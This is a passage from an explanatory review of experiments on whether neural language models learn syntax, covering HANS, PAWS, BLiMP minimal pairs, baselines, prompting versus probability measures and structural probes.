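McCoy and colleagues got better evidence by withholding some templates from the extra training and testing the models on those. One withheld template tested whether models would reject the inference from *the actors called the banker who the tourists saw* to *the banker called the tourists*. BERT correctly rejected 84 per cent of these inferences, compared with 4 per cent for ESIM, 2 per cent for SPINN and none for Decomposable Attention. BERT also accepted all the valid inferences from sentences with relative clauses, which were withheld too, so it wasn't just answering "no" more often. Before the extra training, BERT seems to have had some knowledge of relative clauses that the other models lacked.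 It is unclear whether this knowledge came from pretraining or from the Transformer design, because BERT differed from the other models in both.

With passives, BERT apparently replaced the old surface rule with a new one instead, giving all passives the same label. When the extra training included only invalid inferences from passive sentences, BERT rejected every valid one, and when it included only valid inferences, BERT accepted every invalid one. The retraining also helped unevenly with comparisons such as *the cat is not more nasty than the dog*, a construction absent from HANS. Accuracy on invalid inferences rose from 28 to 73 per cent for short sentences but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones.

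### PAWS and its own cue

*Flights from New York to Florida* and *flights from Florida to New York* contain the same words but mean different things. A model that confuses such sentences loses little accuracy on the Quora question pairs in GLUE, because only about 1,000 of the 400,000 pairs have identical words, and 80 per cent of those are paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) created *PAWS* to supply more pairs that have the same words but different meanings. Their program labelled each word by its part of speech, or as the name of a person or place, and swapped words that had the same label. It kept a new sentence only if a language model scored it as nearly as natural as the original. Five people then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase.

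BERT fine-tuned on the ordinary Quora pairs scored 90.5 per cent on them and 33.5 per cent on the PAWS version. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised its PAWS score to 85.0 per cent and left its Quora score unchanged. The same addition raised a bag-of-words model's PAWS score from 29.0 to 30.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that PAWS measures sensitivity to word order and structure.

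The gap between 30 and 85 overstates how much structure BERT had to learn. Only 31.3 per cent of these pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "no" would score about 69, if the test portion has the same proportions. BERT began near the score for always answering "yes", and some 35 of the 51.5 points it gained could have come from switching its usual answer from "yes" to "no" for sentences with matching words. The bag-of-words model had little chance to make that switch. It accepts a pair when its encodings of the two sentences are similar enough, and the encodings of PAWS pairs are almost identical, so if it accepts ordinary Quora paraphrases it will accept nearly all PAWS pairs.

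Zhang and colleagues also tested Decomposable Attention, the order-blind model from HANS, and it is a fairer baseline. After training on PAWS, it scored 67.4 per cent, no better than always answering "no". But its area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks paraphrases above other pairs, was 51.1, compared with about 31 for random ranking and 83.1 for BERT. So the words alone carry some information about the label, even when both sentences contain the same ones. In a larger, better balanced set that Zhang and colleagues made from Wikipedia sentences, 44.2 per cent of pairs are paraphrases. On that set, the order-blind models scored 56 to 57 per cent, about the same as always answering "no", and BERT scored 90.4.

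Yu and Ettinger (2021), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, found that the distance a swapped word moves is a different cue in the Quora version. Between *can a bad person become good?* and *can a good person become bad?*, the word *bad* moves three places in a six-word sentence, a relative distance of 0.5. Pairs with shorter moves tend to be paraphrases more often. A simple classifier given only this relative distance scored 71.3 per cent. In their experiment, BERT scored 80.1 per cent and RoBERTa 90.8.

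The distance between swapped words adds only two or three points to the score of about 69 from always answering "no", though Yu and Ettinger treat it as a strong cue. They also show that the models answer "no" more often at longer distances, but an accurate model would too, because "no" is more often correct there. The cue could be somewhat stronger than the classifier suggests, since they measured only one swap per pair and some pairs have several. Even so, it can't account for most of the gap between 69 and RoBERTa's 90.8.

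Yu and Ettinger's main experiment tested whether training on PAWS makes a model better at combining word meanings. They compared the models' similarity scores with human ones for 410 pairs such as *law school* and *school law*, and the scores generally matched slightly less well after PAWS training. BERT's internal states also changed very little. They take these results as a sign that PAWS can be solved trivially. But one would equally expect these results if BERT already had most of what PAWS requires and only needed to learn when to use it. Two-word phrases are also a limited test of what a model does with sentences.

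HANS and PAWS both needed a syntax-free baseline trained on the corrective examples. Without that training, the bag-of-words model would have made all of HANS look impossible to solve without syntax. The baseline must also be able to give either answer, and its score is hard to interpret without knowing what a constant answer would score. BoW-BERT, the pretrained model that reads shuffled words, would be harder to beat on both tests than any baseline their designers used. Even a model that beats BoW-BERT on PAWS may have learned word order from fine-tuning, as the RoBERTa pretrained on fully shuffled text mostly did.

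### Training data that fits two rules

HANS and PAWS test a model on a rule that its training data mostly supported. Another design makes the training data support the surface rule and the syntactic rule equally, then checks which one the model has picked up. The standard case is the English yes-or-no question. *The zebra does chuckle* becomes *does the zebra chuckle?*, and a learner could conclude either that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front or that the main clause's auxiliary does. The rules part ways on *your zebras that don't dance do chuckle*. Moving the main auxiliary gives *do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?*, while moving the first one gives *don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?*

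Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with a preference for rules based on structure, because they all learn the main-clause rule even though they rarely hear sentences that would show which rule is correct. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested which neural networks have this preference. They generated sentences from a small grammar with 75 words, removed from the training set every question that would distinguish the rules, and trained 100 copies of each network. They scored the first word of each question a network produced, which is enough to identify the rule it used.

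Most of the recurrent networks moved the first auxiliary. Two designs usually followed the main-clause rule, with typical scores of 78 and 64 per cent, but this result was fragile. In one of them, the score ranged from 17 to 90 per cent when only the random starting point and the order of the training examples changed.

McCoy and colleagues added a task in which the network turns past tense into present, to test whether these two designs had a general preference for structure. For *my zebra by the yaks swam*, agreement with the subject gives *swims* and agreement with the nearest noun gives *swim*. Every ordinary recurrent network that had learned the task made the verb agree with the nearest noun at least 95 per cent of the time, including the two that had done well on questions. Their use of the main-clause rule on questions therefore didn't come from a general preference for structure,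 and testing them on questions alone would have been misleading.

Only a network whose computations followed the correct parse tree generalised by the structural rule on both tasks, scoring 99 and 94 per cent. Its scores fell to 5 and 7 per cent when it was given the wrong trees. An ordinary network scored only 35 and 0 per cent when brackets in the text marked the structure. These results reflect the networks' preference between the rules rather than their ability to learn them. When the training examples were unambiguous, both the ordinary network and the tree-based one learned whichever rule the examples supported, with at least 91 per cent accuracy.

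McCoy and colleagues concluded that humanlike generalization may require syntactic structure in the network's design. Later work on Transformers contradicts this. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on ambiguous datasets of this kind and found that the rule they learned depended on what they had to predict. Networks trained to predict every word, as language models are, consistently learned the structural rule, while those trained to predict only the output, such as the question, often didn't. A plausible reason is that predicting the statements as well forces the network to learn how they are built, and it can then reuse this for the questions. McCoy and colleagues' 2020 networks were trained only to produce the output, which may partly explain their failures.

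The training data also affect which rule a model learns. Ahuja and colleagues examined whether grammars with nested phrases or grammars that track only linear order give the simplest account of each dataset. Transformers tended to adopt the structural rule where the nested grammar was simpler. However, the linear rule doesn't necessarily disappear. When the researchers removed parts of a trained network, they found some subnetworks within it that follow the structural rule and others that follow word order.

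Pretraining can also produce the preference. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) reports that pretrained Transformers with more layers are more likely to choose the structural rule, and that pretraining on simple language, such as speech to children, produces the preference with about a tenth as much text as pretraining on Wikipedia or web pages. But such speech isn't always enough. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* reviews an experiment in which Yedetore and colleagues trained a small Transformer and a recurrent network only on 9.6 million words of transcribed conversation with children. The questions both networks formed fitted the first-auxiliary rule better than the structural rule.

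These experiments specify the surface rule exactly, and a network that consistently moves the main auxiliary has not followed it. They show that a Transformer can learn to follow a structural rule instead of the surface one without a built-in parser. Because most of the networks were small and trained on artificial sentences, the results are weaker evidence about what any particular large model has learned.

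### *Let alone* across 36 models

Someone who says *I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one* implies that the huge rock is harder to lift. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) tested 36 openly available models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on this implication for *let alone*, *much less*, *not to mention* and *never mind*.

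The obvious surface alternative is knowledge of rocks. A model may expect *lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one* whatever sentence comes before it. Scivetti and colleagues therefore measured how strongly the model prefers this continuation to the same sentence with *harder*, and compared the preference after *let alone* with the preference after a plain *or*:

preference = surprisal of the implausible continuation − surprisal of the plausible one

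Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, so a larger difference in surprisal means a stronger preference for the plausible sentence. The model passes an item if this preference is stronger after *let alone* than after *or*. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The items balance how common the key words are and the order in which the continuation mentions the two objects.

Pythia-12b scored 96.5 per cent, and a model with only 400 million parameters scored 93.3. Larger models tended to do better, but OLMo 2, with 13 billion parameters, scored 63.9. Most models below 400 million parameters scored at or below chance.

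This rules out world knowledge and word frequency as full explanations, but a model could still pass the main test without using word order if it had learned only that *let alone* makes obvious comparisons more likely. Scivetti and colleagues included items that would expose this, in which the speaker couldn't lift *a huge rock, let alone a tiny one*. The words are the same as in the ordinary version, but their order now oddly implies that the tiny rock is harder to lift. A model that ignored order would shift its preference the same way for both versions and get one wrong. Pythia-12b did well on both kinds, though somewhat less well on the odd ones, while two smaller models relied more on plausibility. The odd items work much like the subject-object swaps in HANS, on which BERT had scored zero.

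Success on both versions is good evidence that Pythia-12b uses word order here. The model could succeed without nested structure, by using the rule "whatever follows *let alone* is the harder case", because the two objects always stand in the same places. Scivetti and colleagues also tested the grammar of these phrases, for instance whether a model disfavors *I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one*, which lacks the negation that *let alone* needs. Even very small models did well on this, although knowing that *let alone* usually follows a word like *couldn't* would help a lot. During training, Pythia-12b mastered the grammar tests long before the meaning tests, at about the time it levelled off on BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs. A model can therefore have a good command of form and still score low on an understanding test, so a low score is poor evidence that it lacks syntax.

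### Invented languages

Zimmerman and colleagues used their invented languages to give models instructions that conflict with the patterns of ordinary text. A model could appear to follow such instructions by repeating whatever unusual material is in the prompt. To check this, they listed rare letter pairs in two prompts, instructing the model to write a story in a language made of these pairs in one and an ordinary English story in the other. The rare pairs made up 57 per cent of GPT-4o's letter pairs in the invented language and 0.2 per cent in the English story. Four of the five model settings showed a clear difference. Llama, the only model without instruction training, did not, so this experiment doesn't rule out that Llama was repeating material from the prompt.

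The translation tasks test syntax more directly, because the model must preserve tense, possession and who is related to whom while changing the word order and endings. In one task, an ending that marks the past in the source language marks the future in the target language, so copying it gives the wrong meaning. All the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did. Random strings are a weak baseline, though, because copying pieces of the prompt could also beat them when the two languages share symbols.

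Another translation task closes this loophole by requiring an answer that shares no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with step-by-step reasoning typically scored 0.65, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero. Qwen sometimes produced the exact answer, which is hard to explain by copying or familiar word patterns. But the prompt stated every rule of the language, so the result shows that Qwen can apply a grammar given in the prompt. The only evidence these tasks provide about whether Qwen uses comparable rules when it processes English is that it had to understand the English instructions.

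## Minimal pairs, and asking models about grammar

HANS and PAWS measure syntax through another task, and experimenters must fine-tune a model before testing it on them. Minimal pairs avoid both complications, because the experimenter only checks which sentence of a pair the pretrained model assigns a higher probability.

### Scoring a pair

A next-word model gives every word a probability based on the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the sentence. In practice researchers add up the logarithms:

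log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + … + log P(last word | all earlier words)

The model gets a pair right if

log P(acceptable sentence) > log P(unacceptable sentence)

and its score is the percentage of pairs it gets right. Guessing would score 50.

In *the keys to the cabinet are on the table* and the same sentence with *is*, the first five words add the same amount to both sums, so only the verb and the words after it can make a difference. If a model gives *are* a probability of 0.20 and *is* a probability of 0.05 (invented numbers), and gives *on the table* the same probability after either verb, the acceptable sentence is four times as probable and the model gets the pair right. It would also get the pair right if the two verbs had probabilities of 0.101 and 0.100, because the score doesn't depend on the size of the difference. The RoBERTa trained on randomly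 drawn words could therefore beat guessing on agreement by accident.

BERT fills in blanks, so it doesn't give a sentence a probability of this kind. Researchers instead hide each word in turn and add up the log-probabilities that BERT gives to the hidden words.

### From one verb to 67,000 pairs

Linzen and colleagues compared only the two forms of the verb, in sentences from Wikipedia. In such natural sentences, a model may choose *are* because its training text often mentions keys on tables. In 2018 Kristina Gulordava and colleagues made the test harder by replacing the content words with random words of the same grammatical kind and form. They took the idea from Noam Chomsky's *colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, which people recognise as grammatical although it makes no sense. Recurrent networks lost some accuracy on these nonsense sentences but stayed well above chance in Italian,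 English, Hebrew and Russian.

Yoav Goldberg then tested BERT on natural, nonsensical and hand-made sentences with one word hidden, and it did remarkably well on all three. Its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the recurrent networks, because BERT also had access to the words after the verb. Not every later model does well on nonsensical sentences, as the normally pretrained RoBERTa's scores in the shuffling experiment showed.

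BLiMP (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs), which Alex Warstadt and colleagues released in 2020, extended the method to 12 areas of English grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set tests one contrast. One pair is *many girls insulted themselves* and *many girls insulted herself*. A program generated the sentences from templates, which helps keep length and word frequency similar within a pair but also produces oddities such as *Sam ran around some glaciers*. BLiMP's designers consider these harmless because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues are less sure, because implausibility can affect people's judgements of grammar even when they compare two sentences.

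### Why researchers compare sentences

Probability on its own is a poor guide to grammar, as Chomsky's sentence was meant to show. Comparing two similar sentences should cancel out everything except the grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, work out when it does. They assume that a writer has a message in mind and makes an error in expressing it with some small probability ε. If K different errors are possible, the correct sentence has a probability of about P(message) × (1 − ε), and a version with one particular error has about P(message) × ε(1 − ε)/K. Dividing the first by the second gives

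P(acceptable) / P(unacceptable) ≈ K / ε

When the two sentences in a minimal pair express the same message, the probability of that message cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities, and the ratio is large because errors are rare. If the sentences express different messages, a difference in how probable the messages are can outweigh the effect of grammar. A model may assign a higher probability to *he went to the store herself* than to *Cordelia went to the store herself*, because people write *he* far more often than *Cordelia*. That wouldn't show that the model lacks the rule for *herself*.

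Even a single letter can change a sentence's message. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical *the moon emerge* a higher probability than *the moons emerge*, probably because people usually write about one moon. The two sentences are a minimal pair under Hu and colleagues' own definition, so a pair that meets the definition can still be a misleading test of grammar.

Evelina Leivada and colleagues object to the whole approach. They argue that people can judge a sentence without seeing a partner for it, so if probability reflected grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues looked for such a threshold in GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, using raw probability and several versions corrected for length or word frequency. No measure separated the sentences well. The best one ranked a randomly chosen grammatical sentence above a randomly chosen ungrammatical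 one at most 75 per cent of the time. The models got about 80 per cent of the matched pairs right.

Hu and colleagues reply that their account predicts this overlap, because messages differ so much in probability. This is a good defence of minimal pairs as evidence that a model prefers grammatical sentences. In making it, they also concede that these formulas don't turn probability into anything like a speaker's judgment of a single sentence, which matters for the stronger claim that a model's grammar resembles a person's.

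### What 337 studies found

The review by Graichen and colleagues brings together 3,074 results from 337 studies. The English BLiMP scores come from 25 papers and average 72 per cent. All but 8 of 368 results for particular areas of grammar are above the baseline, and the best model matches or beats people in 7 of the 11 areas compared.

Models do best on agreement, where every median is above 85 per cent. The medians are below 75 per cent in six areas, most of which involve meaning as well as form:

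- binding, which covers what a word like *herself* can refer to
- argument structure, such as whether a verb can take an object
- negative polarity items, words like *ever* that need a negative or similar context
- control and raising, which concern the understood subject of a phrase like *to be happy*
- quantifiers such as *every* and *some*
- island effects, which are limits on where a question word can come from

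Ellipsis also involves meaning, but several models match or beat people on it. Graichen and colleagues suspect this is because BLiMP tests only a few kinds of ellipsis, and violations of these may be easy to spot.

The 72 per cent averages over whatever models the papers tested, some of them very small. Scores rise with model size and the amount of training text, so the figure is not an estimate of what a current model would score. Models that do well in one area also tend to do well in the others. Graichen and colleagues take this as a sign of a general syntactic ability, but it could equally reflect the general factor that Kearns found across benchmarks with little connection to grammar.

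The review also includes 1,557 accuracy scores from outside the benchmarks, taken from 76 studies and covering 113 languages. Scores rise by about 7 points with each step up a five-level scale of how much digital material a language has. Models again score above average on agreement, although 77 per cent of the results in that category come from a single study.

The review also counts studies that examine models' internal workings. Of 147 studies with probes, 85 per cent report recovering syntactic information. Of 140 mechanistic studies, which examine or alter parts of a network, 79 per cent report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. These figures are based on the studies' own conclusions, so they don't measure how much syntax a typical model has. They are probably also too high, because researchers publish positive findings more readily than negative ones. A successful probe is weak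 evidence if it would also have succeeded on a network that never saw a real sentence.

BERT accounts for 30 per cent of all results, and 69 per cent of the studies examine only English. Graichen and colleagues conclude that Transformers encode "a non-trivial amount of syntactic knowledge". That conclusion is fair for English and for models like BERT, but the evidence is weaker for other languages and for phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning.

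### Baselines for grammar tests

A direct test of grammar can have loopholes too. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, found one in a test that Grusha Prasad and colleagues had borrowed from psychology. People find a sentence less surprising when they have just read another with the same structure. Prasad's team gave recurrent networks extra training on 20 sentences of one type, then measured how far surprisal fell on new sentences of the same type and of other types. One type was like *the cake that the baker baked impressed the customers*, and another began *the baker that baked the cake*. Surprisal fell more for sentences of the same type, which seemed to show that the networks represented abstract structure.

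Kodner and Gupta repeated the test with two baselines. One was an n-gram model, which predicts each word from at most the three words before it and so can't represent a clause. The other used the original networks, trained on normal text, but with the words of the 20 extra sentences scrambled. Each baseline showed the larger effect for same-type sentences on six of the seven types. The n-gram model could use short sequences such as *that the*, which is common in one type of relative clause and absent from another. Scrambling kept each sentence's vocabulary, and sentences of one type tended to use similar words because Prasad's team had made them all plausible.

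Both baselines had smaller effects than the original networks, and the n-gram model's effects were about a tenth the size of those from scrambled sentences. But the test required no minimum effect size, so both passed. Kodner and Gupta suggest that local word order and vocabulary together explain the original result. They didn't show that the two effects add up to the original one, so the networks may also have used some syntax. The scrambled baseline isn't strictly syntax-free, because networks that have learned from normal text might partly reconstruct a scrambled sentence. The n-gram model can't do that, so its success alone shows that passing this test is weak evidence of syntax.

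Vázquez Martínez and colleagues looked for similar loopholes in BLiMP and in Zorro, a simpler test with a vocabulary suited to children. Their main comparison was with BabyBERTa, a small relative of RoBERTa trained on about 5 million words of speech to children. They trained two baselines on the same speech, one that predicts each word from the previous four and one that does the same with parts of speech. On Zorro, BabyBERTa averaged 78.9 per cent, the word baseline 63.4 and the part-of-speech baseline 57.6. For each set, they also wrote a simple rule based only on the position or presence of particular words.

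| | Zorro | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Sets on which the word baseline beats BabyBERTa | 8 of 23 | 18 of 67 |
| Sets on which at least one of the two baselines does | 11 of 23 | 23 of 67 |
| Average score of the hand-written rules | 94.0% | 84.4% |
| Sets that the rules solve perfectly | 14 of 23 | 14 of 67 |

(The BLiMP figure is 21 in the paper's text but 23 in its table.) These results make BabyBERTa's score less impressive, but some of the paper's other arguments are weak. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also counted a pair as solved if either baseline got it right. This gave 83.4 per cent on Zorro, which they treat as a sign that surface properties are often enough. But two models with the baselines' scores would reach 84.5 per cent by that count if their errors were independent, and two that guessed at random would reach 75. They also argue that Zorro is a much weaker test than BLiMP,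 partly because the word baseline scored 78.9 per cent on it. In their table, that is BabyBERTa's score. The baseline's is 63.4, close to the 60.5 that a similar model, trained on 3.1 billion words of news, scored on BLiMP. The hand-written rules are better evidence that Zorro is easier.

Those rules beat the 72 per cent average in Graichen and colleagues' review by 12 points, but that doesn't mean models pass BLiMP by using such rules. One rule for Zorro is to choose the sentence whose third word from the end is *the*. A model fine-tuned on labelled examples could learn that rule, but a model that takes a minimal-pair test has never seen the labels, so a cue can help it only if the cue also works in ordinary text. N-gram models also learn from ordinary text, so they are the more informative baseline.

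BLiMP has six sets on subject-verb agreement. In four of them the verb directly follows its subject, and the n-gram model trained on news did almost as well there as the neural models. The high medians for agreement in the review therefore come partly from sets that a model can pass by looking at neighbouring words. In the other two sets a misleading noun comes between subject and verb, and the n-gram model fell far below chance. Neural models that pass these two sets have learned some long-distance pattern, but it need not involve structure. The subject is always the first noun, so a model could pass by making the verb agree with the first noun, a rule it could learn from ordinary text. A sentence such as *after the meetings the manager of the shops leaves* would be a better test, because the subject is neither the first noun nor the noun nearest the verb.

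Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend sentences that linguists wrote by hand instead. Their collection has 519 sentence types from a linguistics journal and a textbook, with eight plausible sentences of each type. After a correction for word frequency, a model that uses only the two preceding words did about as well as BabyBERTa on pairs from this collection. People rated the eight sentences of a type more consistently than the neural models did, with a typical spread of 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 to 0.55 for the models. All the neural models were from the BERT family, so it is unclear whether a large current model would be as inconsistent.

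### Asking the model

Linguists usually find out what is grammatical by asking speakers. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) did the same with two versions of GPT-3 and with ChatGPT, between November 2022 and February 2023. They asked each model ten times whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct in English. Half of the sentences were grammatical, and together they covered eight phenomena, such as agreement when a misleading noun is nearby and the order of adjectives.

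The models were right 57.2 per cent of the time and answered "yes" 74.7 per cent of the time. These figures imply that they accepted about 82 per cent of the correct sentences and about 67 per cent of the incorrect ones, so they only weakly distinguished the two. They also changed their answers from one repetition to the next. The 80 people who took the same test did far better on the incorrect sentences, and their answers became steadier with repetition. Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models are insensitive to the violations and don't have a humanlike command of grammar.

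Earlier that year, Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had warned against this kind of inference, because a model must also understand the question and report the result. They tested three GPT-3 models and three of Google's Flan-T5 models on 735 pairs from BLiMP and a similar collection, SyntaxGym. Comparing probabilities was nearly always at least as accurate as asking. When asked, models that performed above chance did better if they saw both sentences at once. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't prove that the model lacks the rule.

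*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) then applied the probability method to Dentella's sentences. It paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested. By this method, the two GPT-3 models scored at or near 100 per cent on every phenomenon except clauses nested inside other clauses, which people had judged correctly only 47.1 per cent of the time. The higher a sentence's surprisal (its negative log probability) relative to its partner's, the fewer people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67. Some of the supposed errors were also debatable. The answer key marks *Gary still perhaps drives to work* as wrong, but 43 per cent of participants accepted sentences of that kind.

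These results show that GPT-3's probabilities reflect most of the distinctions it failed to make in its answers, but not that it could judge sentences when asked, so Dentella and colleagues' finding still holds in that respect.

### Competence and performance

Linguists drew the distinction between competence and performance for people. Someone who knows the rule for nesting clauses may still lose track of a sentence with three of them because they run out of memory. Hu and Levy suggest a similar distinction for language models, treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as competence and its answers to questions as performance.

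The linguist Roni Katzir rejects any such split. He argues that a person may correct a mistake if given more time, but that extra time and resources do not help a language model, so its failures are failures of competence. Extra time cannot change a single prediction, which is always the same for the same input. But Hu and Levy point out that a model may correct its errors if it writes out intermediate steps before answering or receives a few worked examples in its prompt.

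Andrew Lampinen's experiment on nested clauses concerns the same distinction. Models caught up with people once they were also given a few examples, so the original comparison, in which only the people had been trained, had measured the difference in preparation as well as any difference in grammar. Learning the grammar from those examples seems unlikely to explain the models' whole improvement, because a few examples are very little from which to learn agreement across nested clauses. People could also have learned the grammar from their training.

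Dentella and colleagues' comparison was uneven in a similar way. People pressed one of two keys, while the models wrote free answers that the researchers classified. The researchers also excluded 14 people who misjudged simple check sentences such as *Red is new door the*, but they didn't screen the models this way. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but the older GPT-3 model. Both GPT-3 models still scored near chance, so the instructions can't explain their low accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people.

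If a model's answers are an imperfect report of its probabilities, as Hu and Levy's proposal suggests, then asking the model and comparing its probabilities should give closely matching results when the model is good at answering. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, using 1,048 pairs from BLiMP and from a linguistics journal. The models did well by both methods, but the methods often disagreed about which pairs a model got right. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when their probabilities were compared, but larger ones did better when asked, which shouldn't happen if the answers are only an imperfect report of the probabilities.

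Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers about grammar predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. They found no sign that they do, though they used only the 294 pairs on which models disagreed most, and the result can't rule out introspection in models they didn't test. Still, the answers seem to reflect real knowledge of grammar without relying on the model's own probabilities. For large models, it is therefore misleading to call the probabilities competence and the answers mere performance. A claim that a model "knows" a rule should specify whether the evidence is the probabilities it assigns to sentences or its correct answers to questions about them.

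### How recent models do when asked

Many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, so asking is the only one of the two methods that outsiders can use. OpenAI removed access to the probabilities of one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. The most thorough recent comparisons therefore use open models.

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested six families of models on MultiBLiMP, which has 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages and covers only agreement. It compared each pretrained base model with the version its developer trained further to follow instructions. The table gives the largest model tested in each family. Every language counts equally, and guessing would score 50.

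| Model | Base, by probability | Instruction-trained, by probability | Instruction-trained, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 85.6 | 76.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 83.5 | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 84.2 | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 80.4 | 78.1 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 80.9 | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 76.7 | 74.6 | 54.8 |
| Average | 81.9 | 78.3 | 69.6 |

The averages are low mainly because 36 of the languages are rare or absent in web text. For the seven languages with the most text, including English, when scored by probability, the base models average 97.9 per cent and the instruction-trained models average 94.5 per cent.

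Scores vary much more between models when Chen and Jumelet ask them about grammar than when they compare probabilities. Llama 3 scores barely above chance when asked, although its probabilities are about as accurate as those of much larger models. A tester who only asked it would badly underestimate its grammar. In the two newest families, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the gap between the two methods has either nearly closed or reversed. Chen and Jumelet switched off step-by-step reasoning, so all these scores may understate what the models can do.

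Chen and Jumelet conclude that instruction training damages grammatical competence. In their most extreme case, Gemma 4, 14.5 per cent of the pairs went from right to wrong when scored by probability, and only 2.9 per cent went from wrong to right. One of the English pairs that went wrong was *many details remain* and *many details remains*. But while the model's accuracy by probability fell by more than nine points, its accuracy when asked fell by only two, from 84.4 to 82.3 per cent. If the model had lost the grammar itself, both scores should have fallen about equally, so at least part of the change is probably in how well probabilities measure the model's grammatical competence.

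Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, offers a possible reason. He studied emphasis, which involves both syntax and meaning. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, *Phil gave a book to the SENATOR* is a good answer and *Phil gave a BOOK to the senator* is an odd one. Pasternak tested 17 instruction-trained models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families on 282 such pairs. Every model scored above chance when he compared the probabilities it gave the two sentences. Small models did worse than this when asked about the sentences, but the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked which of the two was better.

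His explanation is that models rarely emphasise words unprompted, so the style makes both sentences improbable and obscures the difference between them. When a model is asked about the sentences, it reads both in the question, so it doesn't have to be likely to write either. To test this, he replaced the capitals and other familiar markers with random symbols, as in *\$:#book#:\$*, which a model is even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but proportionally more for comparing probabilities, and asking was significantly better in more than twice as many cases as before. Comparing probabilities therefore also depends on something other than grammar, since it works best on sentences that the model might have written itself.

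## Reading syntax out of internal states

Researchers use probes to look for syntax in the numbers a network computes as it processes a sentence, rather than in its output. But they must first train the probe to recognize grammar, so a high score may reflect that training rather than what the network has learned.

### How a probe works

A Transformer represents each word as a vector of at least several hundred numbers, and revises the vector at every layer to take account of the other words. A researcher runs thousands of sentences through the trained network and saves the vectors from one layer. Linguists have already labelled these sentences, for instance by marking each word's part of speech. The researcher then trains a small program, called a probe, to predict the labels from the vectors, leaving the network unchanged, and measures how often the probe is right on new sentences.

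Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees rather than labels for single words, which don't describe how the words fit together. In these trees, every word except the main one is linked to the word it depends on, as a subject is to its verb. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's account for a wider audience, uses the sentence *the chef who ran to the store was out of food*. In this sentence, *chef* is one link from *was*, while *store* is four links away, even though it comes right before *was*.

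The structural probe tests whether one can recover these distances from the vectors. It measures the distance between words *i* and *j* as

squared distance = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two words' vectors and B is a linear map, a grid of numbers that can rotate, stretch or discard parts of a vector. Training adjusts B to make the squared distances match the tree distances as closely as possible:

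minimise, over all training sentences, the sum of (1/n²) × Σᵢⱼ | tree distance(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where n is the number of words in the sentence. A single B has to work for every sentence. Hewitt and Manning squared the distances because this gave better results. Pythagoras's theorem suggests why: if every link has length 1 and runs at right angles to all the others, the squared distance between two words is exactly the number of links between them.

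### A four-word example

In *dogs near cats bark*, *dogs* depends on *bark*, *near* on *dogs*, and *cats* on *near*. Suppose a model represents each word with only three numbers, and training has produced a B that keeps the first two and discards the third. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Word | Vector in the model | Vector after B |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 0) |
| near | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0) |
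| cats | (1, 1, 4) | (1, 1) |
| bark | (0.2, 1.1, 2) | (0.2, 1.1) |

In the model's vectors, *dogs* is closest to *cats*, the other animal. Discarding the third number removes most of that similarity and makes the distances more like those in the tree.

| Pair | Links apart in the tree | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|
| cats–bark | 3 | 0.65 |
| dogs–near | 1 | 1.00 |
| near–cats | 1 | 1.00 |
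| dogs–bark | 1 | 1.25 |
| near–bark | 2 | 1.85 |
| dogs–cats | 2 | 2.00 |

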